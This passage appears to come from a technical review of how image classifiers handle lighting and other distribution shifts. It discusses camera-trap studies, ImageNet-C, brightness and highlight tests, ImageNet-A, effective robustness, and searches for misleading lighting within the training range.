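*Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes* (Beery, Liu and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up with the same data, comes closer to testing the effect of light. Deer appeared in only 44 of the 13,553 training images. Beery, Liu and colleagues added as many as 1.4 million computer-generated pictures of deer and measured how this affected recognition of real deer at new locations.

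In one set of experiments, Beery and colleagues added 100,000 rendered daytime pictures of deer at a time, either fixing or varying the lighting, the pose and the 3D model of the deer. Varying each of these made some difference, but adding night scenes helped most. About 49% of the real training pictures of deer were taken at night. Adding 100,000 daytime deer cuts that share to about 0.02%, which creates a strong link between deer and daylight in the training data. Beery and colleagues recommend matching the proportion of day and night in the real pictures. However, they didn't compare errors on daytime and night-time deer, so the benefit of adding night scenes could also have come from the greater variety of pictures.

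They also cut the 44 real deer out of their photographs and pasted them onto empty camera-trap scenes. Changing the background while keeping the deer the same greatly reduced errors at new locations, whereas repeating the original 44 pictures made the results worse. An even mix of pasted and generated deer worked best, with an error rate of 36% on deer at new locations, less than half the rate without added pictures. But some of the empty scenes came from the test locations, so the classifier had trained on backgrounds from those locations.

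Classifiers can be more accurate on night pictures than on daytime ones. *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection* (2020) reports an accuracy of 94% by day and 98% at night, with a separate network for each. Night-time backgrounds looked much the same from site to site, which made the task simpler. A single network for both conditions reached 91%, compared with 96% overall for the pair. The daytime pictures came from three sites and the night-time ones from eight, so the figures don't isolate the effect of darkness.

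### Newer tests and models

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for natural distribution shift, includes a larger camera-trap test called iWildCam. Models again train on pictures from some cameras and are tested on pictures from others. The usual score is macro F1, which combines, for each species, the share of its pictures the model identifies and the share of the model's labels for that species that are correct. The results are averaged over species, so rare animals count as much as common ones.

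FLYP, a 2022 method for adapting vision-language models, which are trained on images and text, has the highest score at new locations on Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, a third-party list of published results. It scores 46 out of 100 there, compared with 59.9 at familiar locations on Wizwand's *Wildlife Species Classification on WILDS-iWildCam ID (test)*. Such lists can miss newer papers, and small leads mean little here because *Improving Baselines in the Wild* found only a weak correlation between scores on iWildCam's validation and test images. The gap between FLYP's two scores also doesn't measure the effect of light alone, since *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) attributes the shift between cameras to illumination, camera angle and background together.

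Newer models do well at many locations but not all. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a vision-language model for biology, on 546 camera traps, giving it a list of the species to expect at each one. Without further training, the model exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 cameras but reached only 50–80% at another 162.

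Training the model further on a camera's own earlier pictures often made it worse. At 20 sample cameras, average accuracy on the following period fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. A more careful method, which changed fewer parameters and corrected for the unequal numbers of each species, raised it to 82.2%. Jeon and colleagues blame scarce pictures of some species, as well as changes in light, weather, vegetation and the mix of animals over time. A month dominated by one species has its own light and foliage, so the model could learn to associate them with that species, as in the tank story. But scarce data probably explains much of the problem, since ordinary retraining on pictures from all periods still did worse than no retraining at 214 of the 546 cameras.

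*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) reports that a model for identifying African species was 90.1% accurate on datasets outside its training data. Accuracy varied only from 89.4% to 91.3% between desert, savanna and woodland, which suggests that the model doesn't depend on one kind of background. Its most common errors, often in infrared pictures, were between similar-looking animals, such as spotted hyenas labelled as jackals.

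*Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which describes a model for British mammals, warns that such models tend to "learn the cameras as much as the animals". It also reports that the model occasionally confuses roe deer and red deer, especially at a distance and under infrared light. This error need not involve a shortcut, because the two species have similar outlines and coat tones, and an infrared picture taken from far away may not contain enough detail to tell them apart.

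## ImageNet-C and new photographs: measuring the average loss of accuracy

Pictures from two camera traps differ in light, background and animals, so it is hard to tell which difference caused an error. Researchers can avoid this problem by digitally altering one thing in ordinary photographs. The correct label stays the same, and they know exactly what changed and by how much. To measure the average loss of accuracy, they fix a list of alterations in advance, apply all of them to every picture and count the errors. They do not search for the alteration that most harms a particular model.

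### Fifteen computed corruptions

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, is a standard test of this kind. It contains 75 altered versions of each validation image from the usual 1,000-class ImageNet, made by applying 15 types of change, called corruptions, at five strengths. Three corruptions add noise and four add blur. Another four imitate outdoor conditions: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness. The last four change the contrast, stretch small regions, pixelate the image or compress it as a JPEG file.

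Only two of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, brightness and contrast, concern light directly. Hendrycks and Dietterich include brightness because daylight varies, and contrast because it depends on the lighting as well as on the object's colour. Both alter the whole image. No corruption adds a cast shadow, moves the light source or changes its colour, so a good score on ImageNet-C is little evidence that a model can recognise a half-shaded road sign.

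Some corruptions are harder than others for every model. To allow for this, the score divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, on the same corruption:

corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at the five strengths) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five strengths)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 results. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

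Suppose a network misclassifies 25%, 27%, 30%, 35% and 43% of the images at the five strengths of brightness, and AlexNet misclassifies 46%, 50%, 56%, 62% and 66%. The sums are 160 and 280, so the network's corruption error for brightness is 160 ÷ 280 = 57%. These error rates are invented, but the result matches the published value for ResNet-50, a widely used network. ResNet-50's corruption errors for the other 14 corruptions range from 66% for fog to 89% for frosted-glass blur, with 71% for contrast. Its mCE is 76.7%.

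A network can have a low corruption error just because it is more accurate than AlexNet on all pictures. On unaltered images, ResNet-50 has an error rate of 23.9% and AlexNet 43.5%, a ratio of 55%. The corruption error for brightness is 57%, close to that ratio, so ResNet-50 keeps nearly all of its lead over AlexNet when the brightness changes, but it loses most of that lead under frosted-glass blur.

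Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculate a relative version, which subtracts each network's error rate on unaltered images before dividing. In the invented example, this gives (160 − 5 × 23.9) ÷ (280 − 5 × 43.5) = 40.5 ÷ 62.5 = 65%. The real average for ResNet-50 over all 15 corruptions is 105%, which means that it lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet did. They conclude that classifiers became more accurate from AlexNet to ResNet but hardly any more robust.

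The mean also depends on which corruptions are in the list. Brightness and contrast are 2 of the 15, so a network that improved by 15 points on both would lower its mCE by only 2 points. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) criticizes the list for including three kinds of noise and four of blur but no occlusion, translation or rotation. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruptions as an average weighted by how often each one occurs in the world, but the mCE weights all 15 types equally, so although it is useful for comparing models, it doesn't predict how often a camera will fail.

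A companion test, ImageNet-P, turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames that changes in small steps, for example in brightness, and counts how often a classifier's label changes from one frame to the next. When the picture was gradually rescaled, ResNet-18, a small network, changed its label between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time, though nobody had searched for frames that would confuse it.

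Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested ways to lower mCE. Evening out the contrast within small regions of each image, and training the network a little further on the results, lowered ResNet-50's mCE only from 76.7% to 74.5%. A larger network, ResNeXt-101, had an mCE of 62.2%. Adding copies of the training images repainted in the style of artworks lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 69.3%. Adding altered copies of images to the training data is called data augmentation. It makes the altered kind of image more common in training, so errors on it count for more in the average loss.

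### Accuracy at stepped brightness levels

ImageNet-C combines five strengths into one number, which doesn't show the strength at which errors begin. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, measured accuracy at 24 separate brightness levels. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of the 1,000 classes and, for each level, multiplied all red, green and blue values by the same number, between 0.5 and 2.9. They set any result above 255, the maximum, to 255. This method is much like the NRTK module described earlier and, despite the paper's title, adds no shadows.

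The table gives the percentage of correct answers at four of these levels and for the unaltered images (× 1).

| Network | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 2 | × 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.0 | 85.8 | 80.6 | 71.6 | 53.9 |
| VGG-19 | 76.1 | 82.5 | 76.2 | 65.6 | 45.4 |
| DenseNet | 79.0 | 82.2 | 77.3 | 69.3 | 53.2 |
| MobileNet | 73.9 | 80.7 | 74.5 | 64.4 | 46.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 72.2 | 75.9 | 72.8 | 66.5 | 53.0 |
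| AlexNet | 58.3 | 71.6 | 63.5 | 48.6 | 28.5 |

Halving the brightness lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 6 percentage points, while doubling it lowered accuracy by 14. Saturation probably explains much of the difference. Halving preserves the ratios between pixels, apart from rounding, but doubling turns every value of 128 or more into 255. Multiplying by 2.9 does the same to every value of 88 or more, so pale objects lose their detail. Hu and colleagues write that the changes leave the visual information almost intact. That seems right for the middle of the range but not for the bright end, where some errors may come from the loss of information that no classifier could recover.

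Accuracy on unaltered images is an imperfect guide to accuracy on brightened ones. GoogLeNet is almost 7 points less accurate than VGG-19 on unaltered images, but it is more accurate when the brightness is doubled and nearly 8 points more accurate at the highest brightness.

The accuracies are probably too high. ResNet-50 classifies 85.8% of the unaltered photographs correctly here, but only about 76% in Hendrycks and Dietterich's test, where its error rate is 23.9%. Some of the 50,000 photographs may have come from ImageNet's training set. The drops in accuracy are still informative, though they might differ for photographs that are new to the networks.

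Hu and colleagues also tested an augmentation method called AugMix, which applies several random alterations to each training image, mixes the results, and penalises the network when its predictions for the altered versions differ. When the brightness changed, ResNet-50 with AugMix did better than the ordinary version, as did ResNet-RS-50, which has an updated design and training procedure. ResNet-RS-50 also beat AugMix on images more than 1.4 times as bright as the originals. But both still lost accuracy as the brightness moved away from its original level.

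### Highlights from a formula and from a torch

Highlights affect only small areas, so multiplying a whole image by one number does not imitate them. Vats and Jerripothula, in *Adversarial Examples with Specular Highlights*, tested highlights in two ways. In the computer-generated version, they divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into a grid of 25 cells and added a soft white spot to the centre of one cell at a time. They used four sizes of spot, which gave 100 versions of each photograph, and ran these through eight networks.

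On average, the highlights reduced accuracy only slightly. The paper's headline figure, a drop of about 20%, counts a photograph as a failure if the network misclassifies any of its 100 versions. When a failure requires at least five misclassified versions, the drop is about 10%. Vats and Jerripothula consider the average misleading because a highlight sometimes corrects a wrong answer, offsetting some of the errors. They are right about the offset, but the 20% figure is the worst case over 100 positions and sizes, and it grows as the tester adds more of them. If each highlight had an independent 0.2% chance of causing an error, average accuracy would fall by 0.2%, yet about 18% of the photographs would fail at least once.

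For the second version, Vats and Jerripothula printed about ten photographs from each of ten classes on glossy paper. They shone a smartphone torch on the prints from different positions and photographed each print five times with a highlight. Average accuracy fell by about 12%, or by about 35% if a print counted as a failure when any of its five highlighted photographs was misclassified.

The highlights came from a real torch, but the photographs were not a random sample. The researchers had picked ones that ResNet-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, misclassified with a computer-generated highlight, so the losses are probably larger than they would be for ordinary prints. The position and shape of the torch's highlight also depend on the flat sheet of paper, whereas on a real car they would depend on the curve of the bonnet.

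In 41% of the misclassified computed images, the highlight was outside the box that marks the object. Vats and Jerripothula find this worrying, and it fits the camera-trap evidence that classifiers use the background. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the highlights fell outside the boxes. Highlights near the centre, where most of the objects are, caused the most errors. Further training on highlighted images improved only two of the eight networks by more than 30%.

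### People and networks at low contrast

An accuracy of 54% on very bright images could mean that the network is poor or that the images are unreadable. Testing people on the same images helps to show which. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) reported that people did better than networks when the contrast fell. An updated and extended study, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), compared people with three networks on twelve kinds of distortion, using 82,880 human answers.

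Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern of noise. The person then clicked on one of 16 categories, such as "dog", "car" or "chair". The short display was meant to limit the extra processing people can do when they keep looking, because the networks process each image in a single pass. Five or six people took part in most of the experiments. In the contrast experiment, the researchers reduced the contrast in steps from 100% to 1%.

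People did slightly better than the networks at low contrast. Their lead was larger for noise, blur and rotation, and there was hardly any difference when the pictures had no colour. So at low contrast, many of the networks' errors were on pictures that people also found difficult, at least at a glance.

Lowering the contrast brings light and dark areas closer together in brightness, much as haze does. The experiment did not include shadow edges, which are a different problem, so its result doesn't mean that networks cope with shadows nearly as well as people do.

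Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on distorted images. These networks did better than people on the distortion they had trained on, but the improvement did not carry over well to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than guessing on images with uniform noise, which changes each pixel by a random amount, even though the two kinds of noise look very similar to people. If the same is true of lighting, training on darkened images may do little to improve accuracy on images with glare.

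### Do the gains carry over to new photographs?

A network that withstands computer-generated changes to images might also do better on unaltered photographs. To test this, Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. These included the ImageNet-C corruptions, adversarial pixel changes and several sets of unaltered images. One of these sets, ImageNetV2, contains new photographs collected by repeating the procedure used for the original ImageNet test set. Every model in the study is less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original, although people are about equally accurate on both.

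Accuracy on the new photographs is a poor measure of robustness by itself, because a model that does well on the old test usually does well on the new one too. Among 78 models with ordinary training, accuracy on the original test predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Taori and colleagues fit a curve through these models and measure how far any other model lies above or below it:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new photographs − β(accuracy on the standard test)

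Here the curve β gives the accuracy on the new photographs that we would expect from an ordinary model with the same score on the standard test. Suppose that ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test get 68% of the new photographs right. A model that also scores 80% on the standard test but gets 71% of the new photographs right then has an effective robustness of 71 − 68 = 3 percentage points.

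A model's effective robustness can rise while its accuracy on the new photographs falls. Suppose a new training method lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 70% on the original test and from 68% to 59% on the new photographs. A model scoring 70% on the original test would be expected to score 56% on the new photographs, so the retrained model's effective robustness is 59 − 56 = 3 points, even though its accuracy on them has fallen by 9 points. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy relative robustness, and say a remedy should improve both measures. In one test with neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but those based on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the same network with ordinary training.

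The researchers then checked whether models that did well on images altered by computer also had high effective robustness on unmodified images. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a straight line, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

| Unmodified images | Correlation with ImageNet-C-type corruptions | Correlation with searched pixel changes |
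|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Stills from ImageNet videos | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Stills from YouTube videos | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Taori and colleagues conclude that robustness to computed changes often transfers little or not at all to natural ones. The table supports this for the two sets of photographs. For the video stills, robustness to corruptions gives some indication of robustness to natural changes, and the researchers leave open why.

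Performance under brightness changes predicted results on new photographs better than performance under most other corruptions did. But models trained on images with altered brightness had little effective robustness on those photographs. Coping with brightness changes may therefore accompany good performance on new photographs without causing it. Randomly brightening and darkening training images is probably not enough to prepare a model for new places.

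The result concerns averages over large groups of models, so a particular kind of augmentation could still help with a particular shift. For example, Taori and colleagues report that a combination of AugMix and another augmentation method, DeepAugment, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. They don't report scores by type of lighting. An augmentation method that added realistic shadows could help with real shadows and still leave the ImageNetV2 score almost unchanged if few of the photographs in ImageNetV2 contain difficult shadows.

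### Larger and more varied training data

Only training on much larger and more varied collections helped on several sets of unmodified images, and it did not always work. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and models trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained up to 1.5 points. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures from a Google collection scored −0.23, slightly below the curve. EfficientNet-L2, trained on the same 300 million pictures by a different method, lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, only slightly less than the expected 8.6.

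To test whether the number of pictures was responsible, Taori and colleagues trained models on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet. The models became less accurate, but their effective robustness stayed the same. Reducing the number of classes did not change it either. The researchers caution that more data may help only in collections larger than ImageNet, which this experiment could not show.

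Another explanation is that the larger collections contain different kinds of pictures. A random half of ImageNet has the same mix of scenes and lighting as the whole, so collecting more photographs in the same way doesn't raise the proportion of half-shaded objects, but adding photographs from other sources can. This would also explain why size alone is a poor guide, since 300 million pictures may still include few of the conditions in the test. The explanation also fits the camera-trap experiment, in which new backgrounds for the same 44 deer reduced errors but repeating the original pictures did not.

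### Photographs that a model got wrong

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) created ImageNet-A, the collection mentioned earlier, by selecting photographs that a classifier misread. The ImageNetV2 photographs were not selected this way. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs in 200 of ImageNet's classes. To build it, the researchers downloaded pictures that users had already labelled on websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50. They discarded a picture if either version classified any of ten crops correctly or gave the correct class a confidence of more than 15%. They then limited how often the same confusion between classes could appear and chose clear images by hand.

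For dragonflies, the researchers started with 81,413 downloaded photographs. The filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and they picked 80 of those, about one in a thousand of the original photographs. They estimate that people classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% correctly, although ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of standard ImageNet images in these classes right.

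The photographs differ from ordinary ones in many ways, and the paper does not sort them by lighting. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that the networks relied too much on colour, texture and backgrounds that often accompany an object, such as snow with shovels. One network confidently mislabelled a picture "banana" but classified it correctly after they changed the picture's colours. A coloured lamp could have a similar effect, though they did not test this.

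Augmentation helped very little. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A with different kinds of training.

| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.17 |
| Adversarial training | 1.68 |
| Copies repainted in the style of artworks | 2.30 |
| AugMix | 3.8 |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images) | 6.6 |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 7.3 |
| First trained on ImageNet-21K, with about 14 million images | 11.41 |

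Training on the repainted copies lowered ResNet-50's mCE by more than 7 points but raised accuracy here by only 0.13 points, so this remedy worked on computed corruptions but not on unaltered photographs. Using about ten times as much training data helped more than any of the augmentations, and changing the network helped even more. DeiT-base, a vision transformer rather than a ResNet, reached 28.2% accuracy.

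The photographs are called "natural" because nobody altered them and "adversarial" because the researchers searched for ones that ResNet-50 misclassified. These two properties don't usually occur together. An attacker who changes pixels also searches for errors, but creates new images instead of choosing from existing ones.

The filter had already removed the photographs that ResNet-50 could classify, so its accuracy of 2.17% doesn't mean that it fails on 98% of the photographs people take. The other models' scores don't measure the result of an attack on those models, since nobody searched for pictures that specifically fooled DeiT-base, for example. The errors do carry over to other models, which suggests that these networks share weaknesses.

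The selection also affects the results. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on the standard test score close to the 0.5% expected from guessing on ImageNet-A. Above that point, each additional percentage point on the standard test brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. They found no such sudden change in slope for new photographs that nobody had filtered. Part of ImageNet-A's difficulty therefore comes from using ResNet-50 to select the images, and better models can catch up quickly.

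### Newer models and what the tests leave out

Most of the models in these comparisons date from 2021 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the classifiers of 2025 and 2026. The steep rise on ImageNet-A suggests that newer models would score much higher, but recent models may have trained on some of its photographs, which came from public websites. The 2026 camera-trap study by Jeon and colleagues provides better evidence about recent models. In that study, BioCLIP 2's accuracy varied widely from camera to camera, which a single average would hide.

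None of these tests isolates the effect of realistic lighting. Computed changes isolate one effect but simplify it. They alter brightness across the whole image at once and add highlights as white spots that ignore the object's shape. Real photographs contain proper shadows, coloured light and reflections, but if the test set doesn't record where the light came from, researchers can't tell which of these caused an error. A better test would use photographs of many objects under known lamps, with the camera and background fixed, and report the accuracy for each lamp separately. The small NORB dataset comes close, but it covers only 50 toys and six lighting conditions.

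## Rendered objects misread under lighting the model was trained on

In a computer-rendered scene, the researcher sets the position, size and colour of every lamp. They can move one lamp and keep the object, camera and background exactly the same, which is hard to do with thousands of photographs. The researcher also chooses the lighting in the training images, so they can test whether a classifier makes errors because it had too little training on the lighting in question, an explanation that fits many of the errors described so far. If that were the whole explanation, a classifier trained on the full range of lighting should make few errors within that range.

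In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images with lighting drawn evenly from a fixed range, then searched the same range for lighting that made the networks fail. They found such lighting for a large share of the images they started from.

### Half a million pictures with evenly drawn light

The objects came from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models. The researchers chose 40 models from each of 11 categories and rendered every model under 1,000 random combinations of camera and lighting settings, for a total of 440,000 images, which they round to half a million.

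Ten numbers describe the camera's position, the point it is aimed at, its tilt and its field of view. Eleven more describe each lamp's position, aim, size, and strength in red, green and blue. A scene has one to four lamps, so 21 to 54 numbers describe it completely. The lamps can be in any direction from the object, 1 to 8 units away. The rendering program simulates the physics of light, so objects can cast shadows on themselves and lamps of different colours can light different sides.

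Madan and colleagues sampled the camera and lighting settings in the same way for every category, so the lighting gave no clue to the label and the networks could not learn a shortcut like the one in the tank story. All the objects also had the same plain material and the same background. This removed clues from paint and scenery, but it made the task unlike recognising objects in ordinary photographs. Because every surface had the same reflectance, all differences in brightness within an object came from the light, and the networks could use only outlines, shading and shadows.

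The researchers tested the networks on new random pictures of the same 440 objects, and on pictures of ten new objects per category. Both tests used camera and lighting settings from the same ranges as in training, so neither involved a distribution shift in lighting.

### Searching near a correct answer

Random test pictures show how often a network fails, but not how close a correctly classified picture is to an error. To find nearby errors, the researchers used a method they call CMA-Search. It is an evolution strategy, which means that it tries a batch of random variations, keeps the most promising ones and varies those again. For lighting, it works as follows:

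1. Draw a new scene at random, and check that the network classifies it correctly.
2. Draw a batch of light settings close to the original ones, within the range used in training. The object and the camera stay the same.
3. Render a picture for each setting and run it through the network. If the network misclassifies any of them, stop.
4. Otherwise, rank the settings by the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Centre the next batch on the settings with the lowest probabilities, and spread it further in the directions that lowered them.
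5. Repeat for up to 15 rounds.

Suppose a network assigns the label "chair" a probability of 70% for a picture of a chair, and 74%, 69%, 66%, 58% and 52% under five nearby light settings. All five are still classified correctly, but the last two are closer to an error, so the search draws its next batch of settings around them. It stops when another label becomes more probable than "chair" or after 15 rounds.

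CMA-Search is a black-box method. Madan and colleagues also tried following gradients through the renderer, but this worked poorly with so few parameters to adjust. Other researchers had already searched for lighting that causes misclassification, but they did not keep it within the training range, so unfamiliar light could have caused the errors they found. *When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, 2025) applies the same family of search to relit photographs.

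The table shows the accuracy of seven networks and the results of the searches, all in percent. The attack rate is the share of correctly classified pictures for which the search found an error nearby. The average change is the average distance between the original settings and the ones that caused the error, as a share of the range.

| Network | Accuracy, same objects | Accuracy, new objects | Attack rate, light | Average change, light | Attack rate, camera | Average change, camera |
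|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75 | 70 | 42 | 6.52 | 71 | 1.83 |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76 | 70 | 36 | 5.36 | 58 | 1.79 |
| Anti-aliased network | 82 | 74 | 40 | 7.03 | 45 | 2.32 |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80 | 72 | 25 | 6.72 | 53 | 2.22 |
| ViT | 58 | 59 | 65 | 4.63 | 85 | 1.34 |
| DeiT | 63 | 64 | 51 | 4.54 | 85 | 1.27 |
| DeiT, distilled | 64 | 65 | 55 | 4.49 | 86 | 1.22 |

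The two networks in the middle of the list are designed so that their answers depend less on where an object appears in the frame. The last three, all vision transformers, were less accurate and easier to mislead than the other networks, perhaps because transformers usually need more training data. All seven designs date from 2021 or earlier.

The figures differ between versions of the study. The original preprint, *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting* (Madan, Sasaki and colleagues, 2021), reported errors in 33% of cases for lighting changes of less than 11.6%, and in over 71% for camera changes of less than 3.6%. The table uses figures from a 2023 revision. The abstract of the journal version, *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search* (2025), repeats the 42% for light and "over 71%" for the camera but gives no average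 changes, so the averages of 6.52% and 1.83% are less certain than the attack rates.

### What an attack rate of 42% means

Rendering is slow, so each repeat used only 20 starting pictures, and each attack rate is the average of ten repeats. If every repeat used new pictures, each rate is based on 200 pictures, and chance could shift a rate of 42% by about 7 points either way. Chance could therefore explain the difference between 42% and 36%, but not the much larger one between 65% and 25%.

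The effect of a 6.52% change depends on how far the lamp is from the object. Lamp positions span 16 units in each dimension, 8 on either side of the centre, so if only the position changes, 6.52% is about one unit. Moving a lamp sideways by that much changes the direction of its light by about 7° if the lamp is 8 units from the object, but by about 45° if it is 1 unit away. People would probably notice the 45° change, but they would still expect the same label. The changes also varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 5.68 percentage points for ResNet-18.

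The networks' low accuracy is a bigger problem for the interpretation. ResNet-18 misclassified a quarter of the random pictures of familiar objects, so we should expect many correctly classified pictures to have errors nearby. ViT had the lowest accuracy and the highest attack rate for light, which fits this explanation. But the anti-aliased network was the most accurate and still had an attack rate of 40%, so accuracy does not determine how easily a search finds errors.

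An attack rate also doesn't measure how often errors occur by chance. If 1 in 200 of the nearby light settings causes an error, as in the lamp example in the first section, 100 random tries will find one about 39% of the time, which is nearly the attack rate of ResNet-18. A hundred tries is plausible for 15 batches, and a search that learns from earlier batches could succeed even if errors were rarer. Running the same number of random tries from the same pictures would show how much the search adds.

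### Errors in a problem with an easy answer

Madan and colleagues also tested networks that were more than 99% accurate, so low accuracy could not explain the errors. Each example in these experiments was a list of random numbers instead of a picture. The numbers were all between −10 and 10 in one class and between 20 and 40 in the other. Any single number is enough to tell the classes apart, and a decision tree, a simple program that asks a series of yes-or-no questions, can learn to do it.

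The researchers trained small neural networks on lists of 20, 100 or 500 numbers (dimensions). They started searches from 1,000 correctly classified lists, keeping every number within the range for the list's class. The searches found a misclassified list near almost every starting list until the training set became very large. They ran for up to 1,500 rounds, compared with 15 for pictures, so the attack rates are not directly comparable.

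With enough training examples, some networks became robust, but the number they needed grew much faster than the number of dimensions. Going from 20 dimensions to 100 required almost 100 times as many examples. For 500 dimensions, even 10 million were not enough.

Madan and colleagues compare two explanations for these errors. The network may have learnt an irregular boundary between the classes, with small pockets of wrong answers scattered among the right ones. If so, better regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting needlessly complicated rules, should remove many of the errors. Alternatively, the network may have learnt a smooth boundary in the wrong place because hardly any training examples lie near the true one. Regularisation wouldn't help much in that case.

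A simple calculation shows how the second kind of mistake could go unnoticed. The average of the numbers in a list also separates the two classes, since it can't exceed 10 in the lower class or fall below 20 in the upper one. Suppose a network wrongly puts the boundary at an average of 5. With 20 dimensions, about 3 in 100,000 random lists from the lower class have an average above 5, so a training set with 50,000 such lists would contain one or two of them. With 100 dimensions, the share is less than one in a trillion, so no practical training set or random test would contain an example that exposes the mistake. But a search can find one by raising many of the numbers a little, without taking any above 10.

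The researchers plotted flat slices through the space of possible lists to decide between the explanations. One axis ran from a correctly classified list towards the error the search had found, and the other ran in a random perpendicular direction. The plots showed a region of correct answers and then an unbroken band of errors near the edge of the class. An irregular boundary should produce scattered errors, so this result supports the explanation that the learnt boundary is smooth but misplaced, at least for this problem.

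The random starting parameters of a network also matter. The researchers took a robust network, trained on 100,000 lists of 20 numbers, and changed one source of chance at a time. Repeating the search gave an average attack rate of 14%. Retraining with the same data and starting parameters gave 22%, and newly drawn training data gave 8%, but new starting parameters raised it to 99%. This also fits the misplaced-boundary explanation, because the starting parameters can determine the boundary's position where the data don't. Two networks with the same training data and nearly perfect test scores can therefore differ greatly in how easily a search finds errors.

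### Retraining on the errors

Adding the errors to the training data did not lower the attack rate when Madan and colleagues tried it for lists of 100 numbers. They added 20,000 errors found by the search to 100,000 ordinary examples, and after retraining the rate was still 100%. They explain that the errors lie inside the training distribution, so adding them only makes the training set slightly larger, when the network needs a vastly larger one.

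This explanation is incomplete. The search found the 20,000 errors in regions that random sampling rarely reaches, so they should have been more useful than 20,000 random examples. A more likely reason is that the boundary can be wrong in many directions, and correcting it in some of them left errors in others.

The experiment also tested only one round of retraining, whereas adversarial training normally repeats the search as the network changes. *Adversarial Robustness in Discontinuous Spaces via Alternating Sampling Descent* (Venkatesh, 2023) combines the same evolutionary method with gradient steps and uses the combination for adversarial training. The failure with lists of numbers is therefore weak evidence that repeated training on lighting found by the search would fail for pictures.

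### From lists of numbers back to pictures

Madan and colleagues regard the errors on rendered objects as further support for the misplaced-boundary explanation, but the evidence here is much weaker. They could not plot the same slices for pictures because nobody can say exactly where the true boundary between two categories of object lies. Without the slices, they cannot rule out an irregular boundary as the cause of the errors.

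Lighting makes the comparison even harder. Raising the numbers in a list far enough moves it out of one class and toward the other, but changing the lighting never changes an object's correct label. The misplaced-boundary explanation can apply only if some lighting makes a picture of a chair look much like a picture of a table, as can happen when a lamp behind the object leaves little more than a dark outline. Chen and colleagues' proof shows that different objects can even produce identical images, although it relies on very strange objects. If such resemblances caused most of the errors, the errors should be more common under lighting that hides the object's shape.

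The researchers looked for such patterns and found no clear ones. Errors seemed to occur across the range of camera and light settings, whereas earlier studies found that people have particular trouble with unusual viewpoints and upside-down objects. But the plots supporting this result show only the camera's position, aim, tilt and field of view, not the lighting. They also show each setting separately, so they could miss errors that depend on a combination, such as a low lamp with a camera on the opposite side.

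The experiment shows that networks fail even on lighting from within the training range, but a shortage of data could still be the cause. Each scene is described by at least 21 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be at least 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, possible scenes, and the training set has only 1,000 pictures of each object. Sampling the scenes evenly avoids favouring any kind of light, but nearly all combinations of object, camera and light are still missing. Madan and colleagues also attribute the failures to this kind of shortage, arguing that networks need enormous numbers of examples to locate the boundary.

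The researchers suggest three ways to reduce such errors: describing images with fewer numbers, choosing better starting parameters, and recasting recognition as predicting a quantity that varies smoothly, with fewer abrupt boundaries. These suggestions come mostly from the experiments with lists, and it is unclear how well they would work for objects in changing light.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to photographs. In another experiment, the researchers used a second model to show the scenes in ImageNet photographs from slightly different camera positions. They again found errors, both in ResNet-18 and in CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI. But the view-generating model could not change the light, so the experiment did not test the effect of lighting. Madan and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't be sure the generated views belong to the distribution of real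 ImageNet photographs.

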